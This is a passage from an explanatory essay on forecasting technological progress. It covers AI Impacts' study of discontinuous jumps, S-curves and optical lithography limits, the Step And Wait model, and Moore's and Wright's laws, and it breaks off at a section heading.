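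All of these studies measure production cost or output per worker, so they provide little evidence on whether design ideas pass from one generation to the next. A company can reuse most of a chip's circuit design and still have to learn how to make the new chip without defects. Experienced workers, in turn, may quickly master a product that somebody else designed. Irwin and Klenow's method also treats research done before production as a fixed advantage of each firm. If design work on the 1M chip made the 4M cheaper to produce, their estimate of carry-over would not include the saving.

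## How often does performance jump far ahead of its trend?

The iPhone 17's battery rating and Intel's Core 2 were large improvements on their predecessors. To find out how common such jumps are, researchers need a collection of long performance histories and a consistent way to measure how far each new record departs from earlier ones.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looks for past cases in which a technology's performance jumped far ahead of its trend. The research group wanted a baseline for judging whether artificial intelligence might improve abruptly, but nearly all the cases come from other technologies, such as ships, bridges and explosives.

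### How the researchers measured a jump

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the suggestions came from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, a Google Images search for abrupt-looking graphs, and a public bounty. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that the bounty offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. The researchers then looked for a metric with usable historical data. A new cotton gin, for instance, might affect the weight of cotton one worker can clean in a day, the cost of cleaning it, or the number of injuries. They set many suggestions aside for lack of data, and about fifty were still unexamined or unfinished.

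This way of collecting cases strongly favours jumps, because people suggested technologies they already thought of as abrupt. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends contain jumps.

For each new record, they estimated the earlier rate of progress by choosing a stretch of the data and averaging the progress between its first and last points. They treated the trend as a straight line or as exponential growth unless it was very clearly something else. For a straight line, the size of a jump is

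*D* = (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/*r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

where *y*₁ is the old record, set in year *t*₁, *y*₂ is the new one, set in year *t*₂, and *r* is the earlier gain per year. Suppose a record stands at 100 and has been rising by 2 a year. The next year it reaches 162 instead of 102. The gain of 62 is worth 31 years at the old rate, and one year has passed, so the record is 30 years ahead of its trend. If it had been growing by 2 per cent a year instead, compound growth would have reached 162 in about 24 years, and the same record would be only 23 years ahead.

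Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, catching up with the trend doesn't count as a jump. If a record stands still for a century and then catches up exactly, *D* is zero, even though the improvement was sudden. The researchers also had to decide when a new trend had begun. After one jump they normally kept the old rate, and after two in a row they switched to a faster one.

AI Impacts called a jump *moderate* if it was worth between 10 and 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and *large* if it was worth more. A *robust* jump also had to depart clearly from an established trend, in a researcher's judgement. Columbus's second voyage shows why they added this condition. It was fast enough compared with his first to count as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but there was hardly any trend before it. *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger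 travel* (AI Impacts, 2019) attributes the difference between the voyages to chance, the crew's experience, and Columbus's intention to reach the same place again.

### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 13 April 2020) reports that, across 37 trends, ten events each produced a large, robust jump and five each produced a moderate, robust one. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess at the trend, but the trend was too unclear for this to be remarkable.

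The project's main page, in its edition of 12 April 2020, gives 38 trends, as does the summary at the end of Grace's post, so the 37 may be a slip. The main page also lists 63 events and 88 jumps. The 63 events are the ten, the five and the 48 combined. The 88 is higher because some events caused jumps in more than one trend. The first non-stop transatlantic flight counts twice because it broke the speed record for passengers and for military payloads. Of the 88 jumps, 20 were robust and 14 were both large and robust.

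| Event | Date | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
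| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

A jump can be many years ahead of its trend as much because earlier progress was slow as because the improvement was large. The height of the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13, so almost any large pyramid would have been centuries ahead of the trend. The ten entries are also less independent than they look, since four are about crossing the Atlantic quickly.

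The telegraph entries depend on the length of the message, which the researchers set at 140 characters. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words, and the cable would not count as an advance if measured on messages that long.

### Thresholds on another measure

Passenger liners gradually became faster at crossing the Atlantic over the eighty or so years before the First World War. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at about 106 knots, roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner.

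Aircraft had become faster gradually. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Engineers improved both speed and range over the next sixteen years, but the gains in speed didn't affect the transatlantic record until aircraft could fly far enough to cross. The record then reflected all of those gains at once.

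Missiles had to pass a similar threshold. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* explains that a weapon could cross an ocean only as fast as a piloted vehicle until the late 1950s. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it can go far only if it goes fast. If we ignore the air and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees that lands at distance *R* moves forward at

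√(*gR*/2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. For 1,600 miles, or about 2,600 kilometres, this gives some 3,600 metres per second, or 7,000 knots, which is also Grace's figure. The first ballistic missile to cross the Atlantic therefore had to be many times faster than any aircraft of the time, even if rockets had improved by small, regular steps. Someone who followed the range of rockets could have predicted the jump, as Grace argues, but someone who followed only the speed of ocean crossings could not.

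### New physics and heavy spending

Nuclear weapons produced the largest jump in the table, after a long period of slow progress. A kilogram of gunpowder does the work of about 0.5 kilograms of TNT. Over roughly a thousand years, this figure rose to about 2 for the best explosives of the early 1940s. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945 reached about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the bomb about 7,000 years ahead of the trend, and more than 3,000 years ahead of the other trends the researchers tried.

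Several unusual conditions coincided. The bomb released energy from atomic nuclei, which store far more than chemical bonds do. A chain reaction also requires a critical mass of material, although the researchers think this threshold explains less of the jump than the difference in energy does. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible until a few years before their use. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that the bomb was already worth building when people discovered it was possible, so there was no long period of small investments that might have produced weaker versions first.

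The jump disappears if the metric is explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, an additional Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT excludes the rest of a conventional bomb, and the researchers had no long price series from which to draw a trend. They suggest that progress may be smoother on the metrics people care about most, because people look hard for every small improvement in them. However, cost per ton is a poor summary of this weapon because it leaves out that one aircraft could destroy a city with it.

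New materials had a similar effect, at much lower cost, in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists thought a 1957 theory meant it could not go much above 30 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about 30 kelvins, and the next year a related one did so above 90 kelvins. At the old rate, that 60-degree rise would have taken well over a century.

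Progress afterwards averaged 5.7 degrees a year, a rate that covers 60 degrees in only about ten years. Grace found sharp changes of speed in 15 trends, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the old rate is a particularly bad guide to progress just after a jump. Part of the association probably comes from the method, though, because the first records of a faster trend look like jumps when researchers still compare them with the slower one.

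### The Great Eastern, and the shape of a trend

When the steamship *Great Eastern* was launched in 1858, it had about six times the volume of any other ship, yet it needed no new physics and passed no obvious threshold. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had wanted it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough traffic for such a ship. It lost money for years before a company used it to lay telegraph cables, including the second one in the table. The Paris Gun was somewhat similar. To frighten Parisians, the German army gave up accuracy and explosive power for range, and the altitude record was a by-product. In both cases, engineers could perhaps have built something as extreme earlier if there had been a reason to.

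AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships because it had no long series for ships in general. The substitution is reasonable. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the largest warship, so the trend for all ships can't have been much steeper. If warships grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in displacement (weight).

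But warships fit another curve better. If *T* is the tonnage of the largest warship, then 1/*T*³ falls roughly in a straight line over time, so that

*T* = 1/(*c* × year + *d*)^(1/3)

for some constants *c* and *d*. This is a hyperbolic curve, which rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite on a definite date, when 1/*T*³ reaches zero. The researchers' fit puts the date at about 1869. Just two of their figures, 1,883 tons in 1701 and 3,759 tons in 1852, would put it at 1874. Since the curve allows a ship of any size by 1869, no ship launched in 1858 can be more than 11 years ahead of it, however large. The *Great Eastern*'s jump in tonnage therefore shrinks from 416 years to 11, and its jump in displacement from 407 to 13.

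The warships show eleven jumps in tonnage and six in displacement on the usual assumptions, but none of more than ten years on the hyperbolic curve. That is a good reason to prefer the hyperbolic curve as a description of the period, but as a forecast it was bound to fail by 1869, because it predicted infinitely large ships by then. The exponential trend predicted growth that was too slow. On that trend, ordinary ships would have caught up with the *Great Eastern* in about 2274, but the liner *Celtic* exceeded its gross tonnage in 1901.

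In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere, who investigated ship size independently, put the jump at about 40 years. He measured length rather than capacity, but that alone can't account for a tenfold difference. If ships keep their proportions, length grows a third as fast as volume in percentage terms, and the *Great Eastern*'s lead in length is also a third as large, so an exponential trend gives the same number of years for both. The more likely reason is that he compared the *Great Eastern* with different ships, and with later ones. No other ship exceeded its length for 41 years.

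### What a forecaster could have known

Researchers on the project disagreed for a while about what they were trying to measure, and eventually separated two questions. The first is descriptive and concerns how performance changed over time. The second is how well someone trying to predict the change beforehand would have done, which requires simulating a prediction. The two often lead to the same calculation, but they can give different answers for at least three reasons.

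Later data may clarify a trend that was ambiguous at the time. The record for ships rose from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 in 1909, or by 0.3 knots a year. A straight line through those two points reaches 106 knots, the speed of the 1919 flight, in about 2179, so the flight was 260 years ahead of the trend. (The published figure of 351 years presumably uses a different stretch of the record.) Compound growth between the same two points, at about 1.35 per cent a year, reaches 106 knots in about 2014, which puts the flight only 95 years ahead. The speeds of later ships suggest that the straight line was right, but a forecaster in 1919 could not have known that.

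People at the time may also have lacked information that historians now have. Quite possibly, nobody in 1945 knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes.

The third reason is that forecasters may know things that a graph leaves out. The first Atlantic cable was very poor and failed after about a month. The second counts as a jump of 1,335 years, but it worked about as well as other good cables of its day. A well-informed person in 1865 would have asked how soon somebody would pay for another attempt and whether the cable would survive being laid, rather than trying to predict the jump from the speed of ships and one bad cable.

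The team focused on description because it doesn't require guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought. Their method resembles a hindcast in that it measures each record only against earlier ones, but they chose the shape and starting year of each trend when they already knew what came next. A sensible forecast made at the time could therefore have missed by much less than a 400-year jump suggests.

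### Famous inventions without a jump

Penicillin was one of the suggested jumps that turned out to be gradual progress. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, or in cases between 1941 and 2008. Deaths fell enormously in the middle of the century, but AI Impacts' *Penicillin and syphilis* describes modest improvement every year for decades. The steepest fall in deaths began slightly before penicillin was likely to have been in wide use.

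Before penicillin, doctors already had a fairly effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet". It was very unpleasant to take, and penicillin's main advantage may have been that patients would tolerate it. A metric that included patients' suffering might show more of a jump, but the researchers could find no figures for one. They also doubted that it would, because treatment had been improving so quickly. Not long before, doctors had been using mercury and deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

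Whitney's cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend in the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. This is a modest jump for such a famous machine, and the data were too poor for it to count as robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be over a thousand years ahead, but gaps in the records could easily explain this.

Critics have objected that a researcher who searches enough archives and tries enough metrics can make almost any invention look gradual. This objection is fair for penicillin and nuclear weapons, where the answer depends on the metric. A researcher could also make almost anything look abrupt in the same way. The team tried to limit this by leaving out contrived metrics and ones that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

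### How common are jumps?

In the April 2020 edition, 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent) contained at least one large, robust jump. Such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend and occurred about once in a thousand years per trend. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six of those 22 tracked something closer to a product's main purpose, such as the cotton cleaned per worker, and they had two jumps between them, neither large. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference is consistent with the idea that people steadily improve what they care about most.

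Chess programs are among the technologies that improved smoothly. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best program on a long-running Swedish list was never more than ten years ahead of its trend, and a point about four years ahead in 2008 stands out on the graph.

Sempere later tried to avoid the bias towards jumps by starting from a list compiled without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He classed 12 of the jumps as "big", which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

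This figure is lower than 32 per cent, as one would expect from a less biased sample, but the two figures measure different things. Sempere didn't require numerical data, so he could include jumps that nobody had recorded well. He counted printing as a big jump, for example. The AI Impacts researchers did not call it robust, because the price of books had already fallen by a similar amount shortly before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. But Sempere relied on his own judgement, and suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps.

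He guessed that about a third of his 12 would turn out to be large and robust on closer examination, which would leave 4 technologies in 50, or 8 per cent. The earlier project had also investigated eight of his technologies, which allows a small check on this guess. He had rated seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, but the project's measurements had confirmed a jump in only three, all of them large and robust.

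Sempere also estimated how long a big jump takes to arrive. He left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the beginning of the technology if that was later. The average wait was 88 years, which suggests a chance of about 1 per cent a year for a technology that will have such a jump at some point, and about 0.1 per cent a year for one chosen at random. The second figure matches the earlier project's rate of once in a thousand years, but this is weak confirmation, because many of the project's trends include long stretches of slow early progress, and Sempere's average leaves out every technology whose jump has yet to come. The average also depends heavily on the starting date. When he counted from the first mention of each technology and included printing, it was 1,055 years.

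## Does a technology improve along a curve or in steps?

The size of a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. The AI Impacts researchers mostly used straight lines and exponential curves, neither of which has an upper limit. Many writers on management instead expect a technology to follow an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a limit. If they are right, a forecaster who knows the limit can anticipate the slowdown. Other researchers find that performance mostly stands still and then rises in sudden steps. If so, forecasters mainly need to predict when the next step will happen.

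### Foster's curve and its limit

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularized the S-curve in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted performance against the effort put into a technology, not against the date. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) explains his reasoning. At first researchers are mostly exploring, so they make many mistakes and performance hardly improves. Once they know what works, the same effort brings much larger gains. Eventually the gains shrink because the technology approaches a limit in its physics or basic design.

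Forecasters often describe the curve with the logistic equation, and put time in the place of effort:

*P*(*t*) = *L*/(1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *P* is performance, *L* is the limit, *k* is the steepness of the curve and *t*₀ is the date at which performance reaches half the limit. Performance grows at a rate of *k*(1 − *P*/*L*) a year. Far below the limit this is nearly *k*, so the curve looks exponential. The rate falls to half of *k* at half the limit, and to a tenth of *k* at 90 per cent of the limit. Using time instead of effort is harmless if people invest at a steady pace, but if a company cuts its research budget, its curve will flatten for a reason unrelated to *L*.

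Some limits are certain. No lamp can produce more than 683 lumens per watt, because that is the output of a perfectly efficient source of green light. The limit in Foster's own example, the sailing ship, is less certain. He argued that the efficiency with which sails turn wind into motion would limit the ship's speed, however much people refined the design. In 2012 a small sailing craft averaged 65 knots over 500 metres, several times the speed of a nineteenth-century clipper, although it could not have carried cargo.

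When the limit isn't known from physics, a forecaster has to estimate it from the data, but the early part of the curve contains almost no information about it. The table shows two hypothetical technologies that start at the same performance and have the same *k* of 0.5, or initial growth of about 65 per cent a year.

| Year | Performance if the limit is 100 | Performance if the limit is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
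| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 |
| 12 | 80 | 288 |
| 16 | 97 | 749 |

After four years the two curves differ by about 6 per cent, which ordinary measurement error could hide. By the time the data clearly distinguish their limits, the slower technology is already slowing down.

### Chains of S-curves

When a technology nears its limit, another with a higher limit may replace it. In Foster's account, the new technology usually starts out worse, improves along its own S-curve, and overtakes the old technology only once. If this happens repeatedly, the best performance available at each date traces an *envelope*, a line along the top of the successive curves that can keep rising even though each curve eventually flattens.

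Suppose three technologies have limits of 10, 100 and 1,000, and each reaches the middle of its curve 15 years after the one before. The envelope then rises about tenfold every 15 years, or 17 per cent a year. This average depends only on how much higher each limit is than the last and on the time between technologies, not on *k*. The record of the technology now in use shows neither.

When the second technology stands at 90, a forecaster can therefore defend two very different predictions. The second technology's S-curve allows a further improvement of at most 11 per cent, while the envelope points to a further tenfold rise within about 15 years. Both predictions fit all the data so far, and the choice between them depends on whether a third technology is coming.

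Aircraft speed records show how an envelope can mislead. A piston-engined aircraft set a record of 755 km/h in 1939, and in July 1976 an American SR-71 jet reached 3,530 km/h, a 4.7-fold rise in 37 years. At that rate, the record would have reached about 16,500 km/h by 2013, but no crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines has beaten the SR-71 since. The line through propellers and jets looked like an envelope because jets had succeeded propellers, which didn't guarantee that another technology would succeed jets.

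### The limits of optical lithography

Photolithographic aligners, the machines on which Kasper lost its lead to Canon, are a well-documented case of experts putting a limit in the wrong place. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, drew on records of every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviews with over a hundred people. (The working paper became a journal article in 1995.) An aligner's most important quality is the size of the smallest feature it can print on a wafer. In the late 1960s this was about 10 to 15 microns, or thousandths of a millimetre. The standard formula is

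smallest feature = *k*₁*λ*/*NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA*, the numerical aperture, is a measure of the size of the lens. The constant *k*₁ covers much of the rest of the process, including the light-sensitive coating, or resist, on the wafer.

In the late 1970s, experts put *k*₁ at about 1 and the largest practical aperture at about 0.167. They thought light with a wavelength shorter than about 0.24 microns would be difficult to use. Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a limit of 1.44 microns. They concluded that machines using X-rays or beams of electrons, which have much shorter wavelengths, would soon take over.

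The figure of 0.167 came partly from what chip makers wanted. A larger aperture prints finer features but reduces the depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. Depth of focus is 0.5*λ*/*NA*², so if *k*₁ is 1, the ratio of depth of focus to feature size is 0.5/*NA*. Chip makers wanted a ratio of three to one as a margin of error, which requires an aperture of no more than 0.167. Over the 1980s they learned to control focus well enough to accept a ratio of one to one, which allows an aperture of 0.5.

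Lens makers also had to be able to build such a lens. The leading machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, whose aperture engineers could hardly increase. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and Canon and Nikon then made advances in lens design that Western experts had not expected. Meanwhile, better resists and process control reduced *k*₁. If we keep the wavelength at 0.24 microns and change only the aperture and *k*₁, the limit falls as follows.

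| Assumptions | Aperture | *k*₁ | Limit (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better process, in factories | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Better process, in research | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected something else to replace optical machines in leading-edge work within three or four years. They were wrong again, because engineers shortened the wavelength to 0.193 microns and put water between the lens and the wafer, which eventually raised the aperture to 1.35. With a *k*₁ of about 0.27, the same formula gives 0.039 microns, a fifth of the 1994 limit. Manufacturers didn't use the successor, extreme ultraviolet light, on a large scale until about 2019.

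The formula was right throughout, but two of its three numbers described current practice. The propeller's limit, by contrast, had depended on the speed of sound, which no supplier or customer can change. Henderson argues that people in the industry took the two numbers for granted and so mistook present performance for an absolute limit. She adds that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have presented the end of optical lithography as a plain consequence of the formula.

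Improvements in the old machines also raised the standard that new ones had to meet. The first X-ray aligners were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 an X-ray machine had to print about 0.1 microns to be worth buying, and nobody could easily make masks accurate enough for that. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click*, Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner later studied the "ecosystems" around rival technologies, as well as the technologies themselves, to explain why some replace their predecessors quickly and others take decades.

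In lithography, a forecaster would have done better to extend the overall fall in feature size than to estimate the limit of the machines in use, but the opposite was true of aircraft speed after 1976. Neither method is safe without some independent knowledge of what causes the limit.

### When the forecast shapes the curve

People who believe that a technology has reached its limit may stop investing in it, and its progress then slows as they predicted. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part I* (1992), a study of disk drives, Clayton Christensen suggested that a forecast of maturity could be the cause of stalled progress rather than a response to it. As evidence, he reported that some firms got far more performance than others from the same established components.

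Competition can have the opposite effect. Henderson cites James Utterback and Linsu Kim, who found that iceboxes improved dramatically once electric refrigerators threatened them. Gas lighting improved so much in response to electric light that it nearly bankrupted Edison's company. A forecaster who fitted S-curves to these products shortly before the challenge would have placed their limits too low.

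Gans and colleagues go further and argue that, in the long run, strategy limits what a technology achieves more than physics does. They compare two electric-car companies that relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place accepted the batteries of the late 2000s and built stations where drivers could swap an empty one for a full one. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and kept developing its batteries. Better Place sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. The comparison shows that firms can follow different paths with the same technology, but two companies are too few to show that strategy matters more than physical limits. Battery costs also fell for the whole industry, not only for Tesla.

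### Long waits and repeated crossings

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve on a larger collection in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), following 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. They found long periods without improvement followed by sharp gains, and rival technologies whose paths crossed several times or never. Under Foster's account, each technology would trace one S-curve and overtake its predecessor once. Their *Demystifying Disruption* (2010) found the same departures from that account with 36 technologies in seven markets.

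Competing technologies can trade the lead more than once. In monitors, liquid-crystal displays first surpassed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, lost the lead for a few years, and decisively regained it in 2001. In lighting, gas-discharge lamps fell behind arc-discharge lamps after years of stagnation, then moved ahead again with a large improvement after almost 20 years. These reversals make it rather risky to always switch to whichever technology has just taken the lead.

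The number of steps one finds depends partly on how broadly one defines a technology. Sood and Tellis define it as a platform based on a single scientific principle, so they count incandescent lamps as one technology whatever the filaments are made of. Someone who treated each filament material as a separate technology might see two S-curves where Sood and Tellis see one line with a step in it. They would also count a sudden return to the old trend after a long wait as a step, so a step is not necessarily a discontinuity.

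### The Step And Wait model

Sood and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting method called Step And Wait. It treats performance as flat until the next step and predicts two quantities separately, the size of the step (*J*) and the waiting time before it (*T*):

*J* ~ Gamma(*M*, *au*)

*T* ~ Gamma(*K*, *bv*)

The gamma distribution allows only positive values and can take many shapes. Its average is the product of its two parameters, so the expected step is *Mau* and the expected wait is *Kbv*. *M* and *K* are the same for every technology, while *a* and *b* vary between technologies, since some typically take large steps and some have long waits. The factors *u* and *v* adjust for added variables, such as the year the technology was introduced, how many technologies compete with it and how many steps it has already taken.

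Most technologies have too few steps for a reliable estimate of *a* or *b* from their own records. Sood and colleagues therefore assume that the values for different technologies come from a common distribution, which they estimate from all of them together. Without the added variables, their formula for the expected next step reduces to a weighted average:

(*wμ* + *nJ̄*)/(*w* + *n*)

where *μ* is the typical step across all technologies, *J̄* is the average of this technology's own *n* steps, and *w* is a weight that depends on how much technologies differ. The formula for the wait has the same form.

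Suppose *w* is 2 for both quantities, the typical step is 0.5 and the typical wait is five years. Suppose also that a technology has taken three steps averaging 0.2, with waits averaging eight years. Its expected next step is (2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2)/5, or 0.32, and its expected wait is (2 × 5 + 3 × 8)/5, or 6.8 years. Because the model measures steps in natural logarithms, 0.32 means a rise of about 38 per cent. If the last step has just happened, the model forecasts no change for the next five years. For a technology with no steps yet, the model uses the typical step and wait.

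In the fitted model, newer technologies take larger steps after shorter waits. Technologies with more competitors take smaller steps after longer waits, possibly because they share a limited supply of money and researchers. The average predicted wait ranges from just over a year for magnetic storage to nearly 20 years for incandescent lamps.

### The test against other models

Sood and colleagues collected records for 26 technologies in six markets and could use 25 of them. They held out the last five years, 2005 to 2009, and predicted them from the earlier data, so the test is a proper hindcast. They also excluded each technology's held-out years from the shared estimates used to forecast it.

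The rival models included exponential growth, three S-shaped curves (logistic, Bass and Gompertz) and two other step models (Gupta and Tobit II). Sood and colleagues gave them the same added variables where possible and started their curves from the last known value. The table gives the median error across the technologies.

| Model | Without added variables | With added variables |
|---|---|---|
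| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Linear regression on yearly changes | – | 0.55 |

With the added variables, Step And Wait has a median error of 0.13, less than half that of any rival. If the errors are in logarithms, as they appear to be, 0.13 means being wrong by about 14 per cent. Without the added variables, its error is 0.20, only slightly better than the 0.24 from forecasting that every technology will stay exactly as it is, which is also what a random walk without drift predicts. This no-change forecast beats every other model in the first column. Most of Step And Wait's advantage over no change therefore comes from the added variables and not from its account of steps and waits.

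Even that advantage depends on how one measures error. When Sood and colleagues divided each error by the level of performance, Step And Wait scored 0.05 without the added variables and 0.07 with them, while a forecast of no change scored 0.06. On this measure, adding the variables made Step And Wait's forecasts worse and left it tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves.

The largest errors also have little effect on the median. Step And Wait's average error was 1.39 for light-emitting diodes and 1.61 for magneto-optical storage, which on the logarithmic scale are factors of about four and five. The mean of the errors published for individual technologies is 0.41 for Step And Wait, 0.41 for the logistic curve and 0.42 for exponential growth. Step And Wait was very accurate for technologies that hardly changed, but no better than a smooth curve overall. Somebody deciding whether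 to invest in a rival technology would probably care most about the technologies it predicted badly.

The test also put the S-curves at a disadvantage, because some technologies were so new that the earlier data covered only a few years. One type of display dates from 2004, one year before the test period. No method could find the limit of an S-curve from a record that short.

### Flat by construction

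Sood and colleagues measured each technology by the best product on sale in each year, so their record is flat in any year without a better product, even if engineers were making progress in the laboratory. They list the assumption that no small improvements occur between steps as one of the study's limitations. Their treatment of missing years makes the record flatter still. If a later source showed that performance had not changed, they filled the gap with the old value, but if it had changed, they left the missing years out.

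Suppose engineers improve a product by 10 per cent every year, but their company releases a new version only every five years, most recently just before the test begins. If the best product on sale starts at 100, it stays there for four years and reaches 161 in the fifth. A smooth curve that matches the engineers' progress exactly predicts 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161, which is too high in every year but the last. Its average error in natural logarithms is 0.19, compared with 0.10 for a forecast of no change.

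In 2005 and 2006 the median error of Step And Wait was zero. A model is very unlikely to predict the exact size of a step, so about half of the technologies must have had no new record in those years, and a forecast of no change would also have been exactly right for them. For 11 of the 25 technologies, the model's average wait between steps was longer than the whole test. A five-year test on such records favours any model that predicts flat stretches. Over several decades, however, the steps add up, and the average rate of improvement matters more than the date of the next release.

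## How far ahead can a past rate of improvement be projected?

Someone planning for the next few decades needs an average rate of improvement and some idea of how long it will last. Two simple rules provide a rate without requiring knowledge of how engineers will achieve the next improvement. *Moore's law*, in its general form, holds that the cost of one unit of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year. (Gordon Moore's own prediction was about the number of transistors on a chip.) *Wright's law* applies the learning curve to a whole industry, so cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

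### Two rules that nearly tie

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to test six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. The records covered 10 to 39 years, and the hindcasts started from several different years in each record.

Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that used only each year's production did worse at short horizons, and one that combined annual with cumulative production did worse at long ones. A rule that combined cumulative production with time fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

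The near-tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal had suggested decades earlier. Suppose cost falls in proportion to *e*^(−*at*) and cumulative production grows in proportion to *e*^(*gt*). Eliminating *t* gives

cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−*a*/*g*)

which is Wright's law. If *a* is 0.10 and *g* is 0.31, for example, each doubling of production lowers cost by 1 − 2^(−0.10/0.31), or 20 per cent. Production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every record, so the two rules described nearly the same path.

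*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found similar errors for the two rules, using 51 products. It showed that Wright's law has an advantage only when production grows unevenly, since otherwise the effects of production and time can't be separated in the data. In both studies, the forecasts from Wright's law used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict as well.

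Wright's law is more useful than Moore's law for some decisions. Moore's law predicts cost from the date alone, so a government can't use it to judge whether buying more solar panels will make them cheaper. Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, but it can help with this decision only if production causes the fall in cost. Falling costs can also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

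These are two of a fairly small number of tests. For *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), Tsai, Berleant and colleagues searched for work published since 1990 and found only 25 relevant studies of trend extrapolation among 5,498 results. They concluded that there is not yet enough evidence to say whether newer methods involving machine learning forecast better than traditional ones.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

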